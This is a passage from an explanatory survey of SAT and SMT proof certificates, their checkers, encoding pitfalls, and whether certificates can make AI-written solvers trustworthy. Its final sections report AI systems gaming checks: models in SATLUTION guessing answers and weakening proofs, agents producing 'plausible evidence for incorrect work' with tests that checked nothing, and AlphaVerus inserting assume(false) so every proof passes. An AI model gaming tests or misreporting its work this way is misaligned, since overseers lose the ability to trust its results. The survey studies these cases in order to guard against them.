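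Checking an instance is easy because the checker only substitutes j₀ for the general position and compares the result with the clause in the certificate. Finding useful instances is much harder because there are infinitely many candidates. Verus's full query for this one step is about 6,000 lines long, and most of it is general axioms about lists and other data.

The checker must confirm that the name of a new symbol such as j₀ (a "Skolem" symbol) is not already in use. If the formula already contained j₀ = 7, for example, reusing the name would mean assuming that the bound fails at position 7, when the query implies only that it fails somewhere.

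In DRAT, RAT steps can introduce new variables, but they are unsafe in SMT. Hitarth and colleagues show this with the atoms p for x < 0, q for x ≥ 1 and r for x ≥ 2, and the clauses ¬p ∨ q, p ∨ r and q ∨ ¬r. The formula has the solution x = 2. The clause p passes the RAT test because only ¬p ∨ q contains ¬p, and if p and q are both false, r must be true, which makes q ∨ ¬r false. But adding p requires x < 0, and the first clause then requires x ≥ 1, so no solution remains. RAT is safe in SAT because a solution that violates the new clause can be repaired by changing the value of one variable. Here that change would make x < 0 true while x ≥ 2 is also true, which is possible for unrelated Boolean variables but not for statements about the same number. SMT certificates therefore use RUP for the propositional steps and separate rules for new symbols.

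### Certifying the preprocessing

Preprocessing can change the whole formula at once. If the formula contains x = t, for instance, the solver may replace x with t everywhere. Barbosa and colleagues note that earlier attempts to produce proofs had failed to cover this step.

cvc5 covers it by delaying most of the work. While solving, it records a "macro step", which states the result of the substitution without the details. Once it has found a contradiction, it expands the steps that the contradiction depends on. This avoids writing detailed proofs for lemmas that turn out to be irrelevant, and Barbosa and colleagues report negligible overhead during solving for this pass.

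### Bit-vectors

A bit-vector is a fixed-length sequence of bits, which is how computers store most integers. Bit-blasting translates formulas about bit-vectors entirely into CNF, so a SAT solver can decide them and write an LRAT certificate.

Suppose we want to prove that no 32-bit integers a and b have an odd sum and an even difference. Let x and y be the lowest bits of a and b. The lowest bit of a + b is 1 exactly when x and y differ, and the same is true of a − b. The two conditions therefore become:

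- **a + b is odd:** x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y.
- **a − b is even:** x ∨ ¬y and ¬x ∨ y.

These are the four clauses from the first section, so the earlier two-line LRAT proof covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs of integers. A full translation also includes clauses for the other 31 bits and for the carries between them. For instance, the carry out of the lowest position in a + b is a new variable that stands for "x and y". Multiplication and division need many more clauses but are translated in the same way.

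The LRAT proof shows only that the clauses have no solution, so the translation into clauses also has to be correct. Lean's `bv_decide` command negates the statement to prove, translates it into CNF, gets an LRAT proof from a SAT solver and checks that proof with the verified checker in Lean's core library. It then uses theorems about the translation to prove the original statement. Philipp reports a similar method in Isabelle, in which a single theorem states that the clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when the bit-vector formula is. The Isabelle method also handles some floating-point arithmetic, where details such as the several bit patterns for "not a number" make mistakes easy.

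`bv_decide` can also complete proofs from other theories. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an SMT solver written by an AI agent that exports its refutations to Lean. Each theory lemma becomes a separate Lean theorem, and `bv_decide` then derives the contradiction from the lemmas and the formula. An earlier version put everything into one theorem, but some problems have thousands of assumptions, and Lean had difficulty even reading that many.

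### Formats and their checkers

SMT has no standard certificate format, as SAT does with DRAT and LRAT. Solvers use different inference rules, and their developers disagree about how much detail a certificate should contain. A proof step is fine-grained if a program can check it quickly, and coarse-grained if checking it may require a search.

| Format | Solvers that write it | Level of detail | Checkers |
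|---|---|---|---|
| z3's own format | z3 | coarse | Isabelle |
| LFSC | CVC4, cvc5 | fine | the LFSC checker |
| Alethe | veriT, cvc5 | mostly fine | Carcara, Isabelle, SMTCoq (partly) |
| CPC | cvc5 | mostly fine | Ethos, Logos, Lean-SMT (partly) |
| eDRAT | Sundance, a modified cvc5 | lemmas without reasons | Valido |

z3's format dates from 2008 and does not cover all of z3's theories. Isabelle can replay these proofs, but Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, explain that their coarseness makes this difficult. They add that the format has little documentation and some known bugs that z3's developers do not plan to fix soon.

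LFSC's checker reads a file of proof rules, called a signature, along with the certificate, so developers can support a new solver without changing the checker. But users also have to trust the signature, because the checker could accept a false proof if one of the rules is unsound.

Ethos, a C++ checker for CPC (the Cooperating Proof Calculus), also reads its rules from a file. CPC closely follows cvc5's internal reasoning, which does not always match the SMT-LIB standard for SMT formulas. For example, cvc5 mixes integers and real numbers internally, as its *Proof format* page warns. Anyone examining the rules has to take such differences into account. Logos, a newer checker for CPC, is written in Lean, and its developer presents it as verified. *Automatically Translating Proof Systems for SMT Solvers to the λΠ-calculus* (Dunne and Burel) translates a large part of CPC and some of cvc5's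 proofs into another proof assistant, LambdaPi.

The proof format Alethe began in the solver veriT and now has a public specification with 103 rules. It covers linear arithmetic, equality, functions and quantified statements. Carcara, its standalone checker, is written in Rust and has not been proved correct.

Lachnitt and colleagues extended cvc5 to write proofs in the Alethe format so that Isabelle's existing code could check them. This took more work than they expected. Some of cvc5's rules had no counterpart in Alethe. For example, cvc5 derives G from F and "F implies G" in one step, whereas Alethe needs several steps that go through clauses. The Alethe specification was also ambiguous in places, and parts of Isabelle's code worked only with the particular proofs that veriT produced. They changed the specification and restructured much of Isabelle's code.

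eDRAT avoids most of these detailed rules. Its checker, Valido, first uses a version of drat-trim that accepts only RUP steps. This version treats theory lemmas as given and finds out which of them the refutation needs. Valido then checks those lemmas one by one. For linear arithmetic, an untrusted program finds the Farkas multipliers, and a small program verified in Lean checks them. Hitarth and colleagues found that writing eDRAT slowed cvc5 by less than 10 per cent, whereas two other formats had overheads of between 2 and 17 times.

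Part of the saving comes from omitting preprocessing and the conversion to clauses. An eDRAT certificate starts from the clauses, so it can't be used to check those earlier steps, and an error in either could give a valid certificate for the wrong formula.

### Holes

A hole is a step that the certificate doesn't justify well enough for the checker to confirm. Alethe has a rule named `hole` for steps that fit none of its other rules. Another rule, `lia_generic`, introduces any valid disjunction of integer inequalities without hints, so the checker may need an extensive search to confirm it.

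A checker that skips a hole and accepts the other steps has shown only that the formula is unsatisfiable provided the skipped step is correct. Sometimes a tool can fill the hole. For example, Carcara handles most of veriT's `lia_generic` steps by using cvc5 to produce a detailed proof of the same inequalities. Philipp's certificate format for z3, built by AI agents, rejects any certificate whose refutation depends on a hole.

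Because of holes, a checker's acceptance rate can make its coverage look better than it is, as an evaluation of Lean-SMT shows.

### SMT proofs in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

As with SAT certificates, a proof assistant can either replay an SMT proof step by step or run a verified checker on it. Isabelle replays proofs, mostly with a separate function for each Alethe rule. SMTCoq uses a checker verified in Coq (now Rocq). Running a verified checker can be faster, but any change to the format means proving the checker correct again. SMTCoq supports two older solvers, CVC4 and veriT (only versions up to 2016).

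Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *LEAN-SMT*, chose replay for Lean, partly because cvc5's proof rules are still changing. Lean-SMT translates a Lean statement into an SMT problem, sends it to cvc5 and turns each step of the resulting CPC proof into a Lean proof. Lean's kernel then checks the whole. CPC has more than 662 rules, of which Lean-SMT supports about 200:

- **163 rules** correspond to theorems that the team proved in Lean.
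- **37 rules** need small programs that combine several theorems.
- **5 rules** involve longer computations, such as simplifying polynomials, which verified programs carry out.

One of the 37 rules adds inequalities, as in the Farkas example. Each of the two inequalities being added may use <, ≤ or =, which gives nine combinations. Each may also involve integers or real numbers, so proving every case separately would take 36 theorems. Mohamed and colleagues instead proved nine general theorems that cover both kinds of number.

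SMT-LIB and Lean also differ on whether a type can be empty. In SMT-LIB, every type has at least one element, so "every x has property p" contradicts "no x has property p". In Lean, a type can be empty, and then both statements are true. If a proof step depends on a type having an element, Lean-SMT accepts the step only if Lean can establish that the type has one.

Mohamed and colleagues tested Lean-SMT as a checker on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from the 2024 SMT competition, all in logics it supports. They allowed 20 minutes per problem.

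| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Proofs accepted | Accepted without holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

Ethos accepted 98 per cent of the proofs, but 84 per cent were both accepted and free of holes. For Lean-SMT, the figures are 71 and 65 per cent. Of the proofs that Ethos accepted, 15 per cent had at least one hole, though Mohamed and colleagues say that cvc5 produces such proofs "on occasion".

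SMTCoq's total is low partly because it handles only problems without quantified statements. On the 11,804 such problems, Lean-SMT accepted 4,869 proofs without holes, only about 700 more than SMTCoq, while Ethos accepted 6,892. Most of Lean-SMT's advantage over SMTCoq therefore comes from problems with quantified statements.

Lean-SMT took less than ten times as long as Ethos to check most proofs, but its users have less to trust. It relies on Lean's kernel, while Ethos users have to trust the C++ program, its built-in arithmetic and arrays, and the file of CPC rules.

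Lean-SMT is fast enough for its main purpose, proving statements for Lean users. On 5,000 problems from Isabelle proofs, it found and fully checked 2,847 proofs, compared with 2,180 for Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool using veriT. Lean-SMT's total was higher mainly because cvc5 solved more of the problems than veriT did. Replay took less than a second for 98 per cent of the problems.

### Sundance: a small solver that always writes certificates

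Shah and colleagues built Sundance, an SMT solver designed for program verification that writes an eDRAT certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer. It has 13,612 lines of Rust, compared with 519,367 lines of code for z3 and 358,294 for cvc5. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in size, because Sundance's count leaves out CaDiCaL, the SAT solver it uses.

Sundance has separate modules for equality, quantified statements and linear arithmetic. They can influence the SAT solver only by adding clauses, so a log of all the clauses is already most of the certificate. A module can use any method that produces valid clauses, which makes modules easy to replace. Sundance also does little preprocessing, so less of its work falls outside the certificate. Shah and colleagues extended eDRAT with lines for instances and new symbols, and labelled each lemma with its theory to make it easier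 to check.

They tested it on 4,086 queries from four Verus projects that they had not used during development. The table shows the percentage of queries that each solver had answered within a given time:

| Solver | 1 second | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundance | 75.4 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| cvc5 with proofs | 60.7 | 90.5 | 95.3 |
| z3 with proofs | 62.1 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Alt-Ergo, which writes no proofs | 54.1 | 77.4 | 82.8 |

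Without producing proofs, z3 solved 99.8 per cent of the queries within a minute. These queries favour z3 because each project's developers had already verified their code with it. If z3 had failed on a query, they would have rewritten the program or its annotations until it succeeded. Verus's translation is also tuned to z3. The results show how well other solvers can replace z3 on existing projects, but they are weaker evidence of which solver would be best for a new one.

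The test also favours Sundance in one respect, because it excluded queries that use features Sundance lacks, such as bit-vectors and nonlinear arithmetic. Sundance could handle 91.3 per cent of the queries from these four projects.

Valido confirmed all but one of Sundance's certificates in the evaluation, and it ran out of time on that one. Shah and colleagues also extended Valido to use other SMT solvers to check theory lemmas. If Valido accepts such a solver's answer without a certificate, that solver becomes part of the trusted base. An error is less likely because the lemmas are much smaller than the original query, but the guarantee is weaker than that of the Lean-verified programs in the original Valido. Checking a certificate also cannot detect that Sundance misread its input, a problem the next section covers.

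### Why program verifiers seldom check proofs

Program verifiers such as Verus and Dafny normally accept z3's answer without checking a proof. Shah and colleagues attribute this to proof production, which slows solvers down and may require switching off some optimisations. The effect depends on the queries. With a limit of one minute per query, z3 solved 98.0 per cent of 11,674 Dafny queries without producing proofs but only 66.5 per cent with them. On queries from F*, another verifier, producing proofs made almost no difference (97.8 per cent without, 97.7 per cent with).

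A failed query gives a developer more work on a program that may already be correct, while a wrong "unsatisfiable" goes unnoticed. Developers are therefore tempted to choose the faster solver. Even a developer who accepted slower solving would get z3's coarse proofs, which are hard to check.

Switching to a solver with better certificates is also difficult because verifiers depend closely on z3. When Verus upgraded z3, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six other projects. A different solver would probably break more proofs. On the Dafny queries, Sundance solved 73.7 per cent and cvc5 69.8 per cent, so about a quarter or more of the existing proofs would need attention.

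### Where people use SMT proofs

Proof assistants are the most established users of SMT proofs. Isabelle does not accept a solver's answer as a theorem, so its Sledgehammer tool needs a proof it can replay or enough information to find its own. Proofs also help solver developers. Barbosa and colleagues report that adding proofs to cvc5 uncovered bugs and made the code clearer. If a solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", the step where its proof fails shows where to look for the error.

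In industry, Amazon uses SMT proofs as evidence that its cloud service complies with security standards. The standard for companies that handle payment cards requires, among other things, that outsiders cannot reach certain parts of a network. Auditors traditionally check samples of the configuration by hand. Barbosa and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, describe a different procedure:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a formal model of the system and on formulas that express the requirements.
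2. A solver proves that the model meets the requirements and writes a certificate.
3. An independent checker confirms the certificate.

In an audit in spring 2021, Amazon used solvers to check rules on network access, default permissions and logging. Collecting the evidence and auditing these rules took less than a tenth of the usual time, and the solvers covered every case in the model instead of a sample. Solvers would have saved this time without certificates, but the certificates helped persuade the auditor to accept the output of solvers that produce auditable proofs as evidence. As of 2023, cvc5 was the only SMT solver that fitted this procedure, and Amazon was using it for these checks whenever possible.

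## How can a valid certificate answer the wrong question?

A certificate supports the claim that a formula has no solution. People usually want to know something else, such as whether a program is safe, and the certificate settles that only if the formula expresses the question correctly. If it doesn't, the answer to the original question can be wrong even though the certificate is valid and a verified checker accepts it.

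Suppose someone needs at least one of two software packages, x and y, and each package requires the other. This gives three clauses:

1. x ∨ y (at least one)
2. x ∨ ¬y (y requires x)
3. ¬x ∨ y (x requires y)

Installing both packages solves the problem. But suppose the programmer encoding it misreads "at least one" as "exactly one" and adds the clause ¬x ∨ ¬y. The result is the four-clause formula from the earlier sections, and the two-line LRAT proof shows that it has no solution. Every step of that proof is correct, yet the user wrongly concludes that no valid installation exists.

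Leaving out a clause does less harm. The solver may return an assignment that breaks a requirement, but the user can catch the error by checking the assignment against the original problem. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable" despite the missing clause, the answer is still right, because adding the clause back can't create a solution. The user can therefore trust an "unsatisfiable" answer as long as they know that every solution of the original problem gives a solution of the formula.

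### Proving an encoder correct

*Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) proves this in Isabelle for planning problems, which ask for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. A SAT-based planner chooses a maximum length h and writes a formula that should have a solution exactly when a plan of length at most h exists. If the solver finds no solution, the planner tries a larger h.

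Two of their theorems matter for negative answers:

- If a valid plan with at most h actions exists and the encoder produces a formula, the formula has a solution.
- The encoder returns an error only if the problem is malformed or contains actions with inconsistent preconditions or conditional effects.

Without the second theorem, an encoder that always returned an error would satisfy the first.

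Abdulaziz and Kurz then used their encoder to test Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner, and found that it sometimes wrongly reports that no plan of a certain length exists. A certificate would expose such a mistake if it came from the solver, but not if it came from an incorrect formula.

The verified encoder is about ten times slower than Madagascar, but this matters less than it would for a solver because writing the formula takes little of the total time. The proof does not cover the code that reads and prints files, and it depends on the formal definition of a valid plan. It applies only to plans up to length h. Showing that no plan of any length exists requires a separate proof that longer plans are never needed.

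### Misread input

An SMT script contains commands as well as formulas. The command `push` opens a temporary scope, and `pop` closes it and discards the assertions made inside. Philipp gave this script to Sundance, the small certificate-writing solver from the previous section (the notes after the semicolons are not part of it):

```
(declare-const x Int)
(push 1)
(assert (= x 1))   ; in force: x = 1
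(pop 1)            ; in force: nothing
(assert (= x 2))   ; in force: x = 2
(check-sat)
```

Only x = 2 is still in force at the end, so the script is satisfiable. Sundance ignored `push` and `pop` and answered "unsat", with a proof that x = 1 contradicts x = 2. The two do contradict each other, and a verified LRAT checker accepted the proof. Sundance's maintainers plan to fix the error.

Other solvers have misread local definitions. In SMT-LIB, the definitions in a single `let` take effect together, so none of them can refer to another. Take an 8-bit variable a and the formula

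```
(let ((a #x05) (b a)) (= b #x00))
```

Here b stands for the outer a, and the formula holds when that a is 0. The solver Boolector uses the new a instead, so it sets b to 5 and returns "unsat". A certificate showing that 5 is not 0 would still be valid.

The checker can avoid this problem by reading the original file itself. Philipp's SMT checkers track scopes and certify an answer only if every assumption in the refutation is still in force, so they would reject the assumption x = 1 in the script above. For SAT, the theorems about his LRAT checker and cake_lpr both refer directly to the contents of the input file.

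A reader therefore also has to examine the parser, or the grammar behind it. The DIMACS grammar is short, but SMT-LIB's is much more complicated. In a review of Philipp's parser for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, the existing tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately introduced errors. Three of them were unsound, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". New tests catch all 18, but nobody has proved the parser correct.

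Like cake_lpr's theorem, these theorems do not guarantee that a checker accepts every valid proof. Philipp made small random changes to verified code, mostly in three checkers, and 96 of the altered versions still passed verification. Of these, 32 differed from the original only in rejecting more inputs. Ruling out such changes would require a second theorem, like the one that limits when the planning encoder may return an error.

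### Clauses from outside the solver

In the 2025 search for pairs of Latin squares by Bright and colleagues, the checker accepted without testing the clauses that were added to exclude known solutions. Each clause covers only the upper-left 9 × 9 part of each square, so it has 162 literals instead of 200. It still excludes just one pair because that part determines the last row and column. The certificate does not include that argument. If a bug made a clause exclude several pairs, the checker would still confirm that the list was complete. A small separate program could reduce this risk by comparing each added clause with the pair it should exclude.

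Symmetry-breaking clauses are harder to check. They are part of the formula from the start, so the checker treats them like any other clause. One rule in this search requires the first square to come before the second in a fixed order, since swapping the squares normally turns one solution into another. But in one of the five cases, the two squares play different roles, so the argument fails. Adding the clauses there could exclude genuine solutions, and the certificate would still be valid.

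Bright and colleagues justify each rule with a proof on paper. They acknowledge that the result depends on a correct encoding, but argue that an encoding usually requires less trust than a custom search program. Their results also match two earlier searches, by Delisle and Myrvold. In one case they found 3,904 pairs, half the number in Delisle's thesis, but the thesis's number turned out to be a misprint.

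The agreement is good evidence but not conclusive. The new search took its symmetry breaking from Delisle, so a mistake there could have affected both searches. Bright and colleagues also cite two earlier searches that missed objects despite independent verification.

A stronger repair is to include the symmetry breaking in the certificate, using the rules described earlier, or to prove it correct in a proof assistant. Both take work, and the proofs of Keller's conjecture showed that certificate rules cannot express every symmetry argument.

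### Programs translated wrongly

Many program verifiers first translate a program into an intermediate language and then turn the result into solver queries. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (Ling, Dardinier and colleagues, 2026) shows how the first step can go wrong.

One of their examples concerns permissions, which verifiers use to control access to memory. Code needs full permission to write to a location, but any positive share is enough to read it. In one scheme, code with full permission can hand out any number of small units, each of which allows reading. The intermediate language has only fractions, and the fractions for one location cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose the translation represents k units as 1 − 1/2ᵏ. One unit becomes 1/2, two become 3/4, and no number of units reaches 1.

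Suppose a method receives three objects, with one unit of permission for each, and fails if all three are the same object. A caller can pass the same object three times, so the failure can happen. In the translation, the method has a permission of 1/2 for each object. If all three were the same object, the method would have a permission of 3/2 for it, which is impossible. The verifier therefore finds the failing line unreachable and accepts the program. This result is correct for the translated program, so a certificate would confirm it.

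The mistake is that translating two units separately gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while translating them as a pair gives 3/4. Ling and colleagues require the two results to be equal. They also identify a second condition, backward satisfiability, which guarantees that a suitable split of the original state exists even when the intermediate language splits the translated state into parts that match nothing in the original program.

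They proved in Isabelle that translations meeting their requirements are sound, and found that violations of these requirements explain several known bugs in the verifiers Prusti, Nagini and VerCors. However, they applied the framework to three translations modelled on existing verifiers, not to the verifiers' own code.

Errors can also enter in the next step, when a tool writes the SMT query. Suppose a user defines a function by f(x) = f(x) + 1. Run as a program, f never finishes. In SMT-LIB, the definition requires the equation to hold for every x, which no function satisfies. Any query containing this definition is therefore unsatisfiable, and the verifier can "prove" anything.

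Tamil Kumaran, Lööw and Gardner (2026), in *An End-to-End Theory for Compositional Symbolic Execution*, proved in Rocq that their encoder avoids this problem. Each function has a precondition describing the inputs for which it finishes without an error. The encoder applies the function's definition only to those inputs and leaves its value on other inputs unspecified. But the proof assumes that users write correct preconditions, which nothing yet checks.

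They also compared their encoder with the one in Gillian, an existing verification tool. They could translate 75 per cent of Gillian's queries, and most of the others contained negative integers, which their theory lacks. When both encoders led to an answer, the answers agreed on all but 14 queries, where the two systems interpret expressions differently.

### Checking each translation separately

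Proving a translator correct is difficult if it is large and changes often. Translation validation instead checks each translation as it happens, much as a certificate checker tests each answer rather than the solver.

Philipp used this method for the last step in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A validator recomputes the query from Verus's intermediate code and compares it with the one Verus sent to Z3, ignoring differences in names. It then outputs the text it compared, and the certificate must refute exactly that text. All 3,726 queries in his tests passed both checks.

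The validator relies on a formal definition of the intermediate language, and that definition may be wrong. Four of the six independent reviews found serious errors in the definition, although the validator had reported complete success every time. In one of the four, the reviewer constructed a name that the validator and the certificate checker parsed differently, so a false query passed both.

Validation also begins only after Verus has translated the Rust program into intermediate code. Philipp knows of three bugs in earlier steps that let the version of Verus he used accept a false claim about an ordinary program. One causes Verus to treat two different bit-shift expressions as equal. The resulting query is unsatisfiable, so validation and certification both succeed. Extending the check to these steps would require a formal definition of Verus's source language.

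### Errors in the standard

Even a correct translation depends on what SMT-LIB formulas mean. The language standard explains this in about 100 pages of prose and informal mathematics, and separate files define theories such as arithmetic.

Philipp found two defects in the definitions. A misplaced parenthesis makes the definition of the signed remainder `bvsrem` impossible to parse, which is fairly harmless because anyone who tries to use the definition will notice. The second defect, in the text on converting a bit-vector to a floating-point number, is easier to miss. Read literally, the bit positions in the text lead to results that differ from z3's on 12,867 inputs, so a checker that followed it exactly would check a different operation from the one z3 carries out. In both cases, Philipp implemented what he took to be the intended meaning.

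One repair is to rewrite the standard in a proof assistant. Tamil Kumaran and colleagues produced the first line-by-line version of SMT-LIB 2.7 in Rocq. They found no major flaws, but they discovered oversights when they tried to prove properties claimed in the standard. The maintainers have acknowledged some of these and will correct them in future versions.

A formal version of the standard leaves less room for interpretation, but somebody still has to compare it with the prose, and solvers have to follow it. The encoder's correctness proof assumes that the solver complies with the standard, but the misreading of `let` shows that solvers don't always do so.

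### Reviewing the final statement

Writing the encoding in a proof assistant, as in Szeider's Lean projects, removes many of these risks. A wrong encoding then makes the proof fail instead of misleading the reader. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they meant, and mistakes are easy to make:

- **Definitions that nothing satisfies.** *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives an early definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd. It included the infinitely many zero coefficients above the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial qualified, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been true.
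- **Contradictory assumptions.** An audit in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found a problem whose assumptions could not all hold, which allowed a trivial proof.
- **Different arithmetic.** Subtraction of natural numbers in formal languages often stops at zero, so that 3 − 5 = 0, as *FormalRx* (2026) points out.
- **Misplaced brackets.** *Fyan* (2026) describes a problem in which the five terms a, a + d, …, a + 4d add up to 70. A misplaced bracket turned this into 5a + kd = 70, where k could be any number. Lean accepted the statement as well formed, and an automated judge approved it. A second judge, which compared the statement piece by piece, found the error.

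Software can catch many such mistakes, but it cannot entirely replace human review. A program can prove that two formal statements are equivalent, but a person's intent is not a formal statement. If the person writes it down formally, someone has to check that version too. A program that works from ordinary language has to interpret the words, and it may misinterpret them.

*Fyan* gives an example from a textbook exercise about ideals, which are certain subsets of a ring, here the ring of 2 × 2 matrices. In the book, "ideal" means a two-sided ideal, but in Lean `Ideal` means a left ideal for such a ring. The exercise's conclusion is true for two-sided ideals and false for left ones. The Lean statement is clear, but only someone who knows the book's convention can see that it is the wrong one.

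Tests can make the review more reliable. People can check a definition by proving consequences it should have if it is correct, or by trying it on small cases with known answers. Philipp compared his formal definition of answer sets with the solver clingo on 958 small programs, and they agreed on all of them. Formalisation also reduces how much people have to read. In his project, a human reviewed about 5,100 lines of specifications, while AI agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust.

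## What does the precedent show about trusting opaque AI systems?

A certificate lets people rely on a solver's answer without knowing how the solver found it. This holds even when an AI system wrote the solver, as projects since 2025 have shown. Some researchers want to require certificates for the output of AI systems in general, including their plans and actions. The success of that approach depends largely on whether anyone can write down exactly what the certificate should prove.

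### SAT solvers rewritten by language models

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system developed mainly at NVIDIA in which language models rewrite entire SAT solvers. The system started from five solvers that had entered the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 rounds, one model planned changes and another edited the C and C++ code. The system then ran the new solver on the competition's 400 problems and returned the results to the models.

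The three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 problems from the 2025 competition, which the models had not used for feedback. The winner of that competition solved 334 on the same machines, compared with its official count of 327 on different hardware. The team ran these tests itself, so the results carry less weight than a competition result would, although the competition's top three entrants finished in their official order.

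Before measuring a new solver's speed, the system checked its answers in two stages:

1. It compiled the solver and ran it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
2. It ran the solver on a larger set of past competition problems with known answers. For "satisfiable", it substituted the solver's values into the formula. For "unsatisfiable", the solver had to write a DRAT proof, and an external checker tested it.

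The system rejected any solver that gave a single wrong answer or invalid proof. Four variants failed this validation. The system also discarded 11 others that crashed on some problems and nine that performed much worse than before.

The checks were necessary because the models sometimes took shortcuts. In trial runs without fixed rules, they tried code that guessed a formula was satisfiable and stopped early, and made edits that weakened the proofs. Of 20 such rounds, seven failed and eight produced much worse solvers.

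The checks cover only the formulas that Yu and colleagues tested, although they write of "strict correctness guarantees". Solvers that passed both stages gave no wrong answers on the competition problems, but they might still give one on another formula. Users don't have to establish that a solver is always right, because it writes a proof with each "unsatisfiable" answer and they can check that proof themselves.

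Checking the output is especially useful here because nobody fully understands the new solvers. The researchers had limited knowledge of how to change a solver's core safely. The code grew by more than 10,000 lines, and the changes were so entangled that they could not measure the effect of each one.

The proofs guard against wrong answers, but not against tailoring a solver to the performance measure. The solvers improved most on unsatisfiable formulas when the feedback was mainly the number of problems solved, and the improvement shifted to satisfiable formulas when the feedback included a score based on running time. The team withheld that score for the first 33 rounds to keep the models from tailoring the solver to it.

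Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave the language model less freedom in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*. Their system, AutoModSAT, lets it rewrite only seven functions of a simplified solver, such as the one that decides when to restart the search. The resulting solver solved 18 of 20 register-allocation problems, while Kissat solved four on average. It solved about 66 of the 80 problems in another family, while Kissat with tuned settings solved about 76.

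Restarting at a bad moment should only slow the solver down, because a restart doesn't change what follows from the formula. But the new code can contain bugs. Sun and colleagues warn that one generated function would cause problems in a parallel solver because of how it stores data. Restricting the model therefore reduces the risk of wrong answers, but a certificate is still worth having.

### An SMT solver without human-written code

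*LLM2SMT* gave an AI agent the larger task of writing an SMT solver from scratch. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers wrote no code themselves and inspected very little of the agent's. The solver handles only equality and functions. Its first version did not support "and", "or" or "not". A later bug let it treat true and false as equal, so it wrongly reported some formulas as unsatisfiable. The agent could fix such bugs once it had a failing example, and a separate program found more examples by comparing the solver with an established one on random formulas.

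The finished solver was competitive, solving 7,468 benchmark problems in its one theory, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. But Lean confirmed only 285 of the solver's 4,169 exported refutations, or about 7 per cent. In 2,244 cases, Lean's automatic prover failed on a step, and the other failures exceeded limits on time or recursion.

These failures show that the agent had trouble working out which steps Lean needed. The researchers found no erroneous proofs, so the failures are not evidence that the solver's answers were wrong. For one type of problem, the researchers had to write an example proof before the agent could produce similar ones. An AI system can thus be good at finding answers but bad at justifying them, and benchmark scores for the answers don't measure how well it justifies them.

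### Checkers written by AI agents

If AI agents also write the checker, it needs a proof of correctness. Philipp had agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, extend z3 and the answer-set solver clingo to write certificates. The agents also wrote the checkers and proved them correct. Humans reviewed only the specifications and did not read the generated code or the proofs, because Isabelle or Verus had to accept each proof.

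Most certificate formats have two checkers. Isabelle generates one from verified definitions, and the other is a faster Rust program that the agents verified with Verus. This is circular because Verus relies on z3, whose results the checkers are meant to check. Philipp therefore had z3 write a certificate for every query that Verus sent while verifying the checkers, and he checked those certificates. Each one also had to pass a checker generated by Isabelle, which does not depend on Verus.

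All 3,726 SMT queries mentioned in the previous section passed, and checking them took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the programs. For answer-set programming, both checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. The verified SAT checker was as fast as lrat-trim on one thread, and on eight threads it took 38 per cent of lrat-trim's time.

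The agents' own tests were much less reliable than the proofs. Agents missed their own errors, described earlier, in Philipp's parser, printed verdicts and translation check, even though they had tested their work. Another test, meant to compare files, compared none because it had the wrong file names. Independent reviews, comparisons between tools and deliberately introduced errors exposed most of these problems. Philipp concludes that "agents produce plausible evidence for incorrect work", and that only checks they cannot influence count as evidence. A separate test of the safeguards around the agents' work found several gaps, which he then closed, but the checkers rejected every false certificate.

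Philipp cannot tell whether his agents' errors were honest mistakes or attempts to game the tests, but he cites a clear case of gaming in an earlier project, AlphaVerus. Its model learned to insert `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept a contradiction as true, so that every proof succeeds. In a similar project, AutoVerus, a filter rejected 12 per cent of the proposed proofs as unsafe.

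The results come from a single author. The SMT queries came from the three checkers and from 17 example programs that Philipp or an agent had written. He designed the certificate format for this code, so the perfect score does not predict how well the format would work on other programs. The agents also all used models from one family, so a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent whose work it reviews. Anyone can still recheck the certificates without repeating the agents' work.

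Philipp also suggests using the checkers to train coding agents. If an agent earned a reward only when a certificate passed, it could not gain by exploiting a bug in the solver, though it could still exploit a specification that was too weak.

### The argument from precedent

Nobody can follow a modern SAT solver's search, and some of the newest solver code was not written by people. Yet anyone can trust a solver's "unsatisfiable" answer once a verified checker has accepted its proof. The argument from precedent is that people could likewise trust an AI system without understanding how it works, if it had to supply a checkable certificate with each output.

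People who check a certificate don't need to know the goals of the system that produced it. Most solver bugs are accidents, and ordinary tests catch many of them. An AI system might instead produce work that is wrong but designed to pass the tests. The theorem about cake_lpr still applies, because it holds for every certificate, including one from an attacker.

The argument requires four things:

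- an exact specification of what the output should achieve,
- a certificate small enough to write, store and check,
- a producer that can write it, and
- a sound checker.

If the certificate would be too large, or the system can't write one, users get no assurance, but they know they have none. A wrong specification or a faulty checker is more dangerous because the check appears to succeed.

SAT solving meets these conditions unusually well. The formula is an exact specification, and the solver produces most of the certificate just by logging its deductions. A log of a neural network's multiplications and additions would show how it reached its output, but wouldn't prove the output right. Constructing a certificate is therefore a separate task for an AI system, and it may be harder than producing the answer, as it was in *LLM2SMT*.

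### AI-written mathematics in Lean
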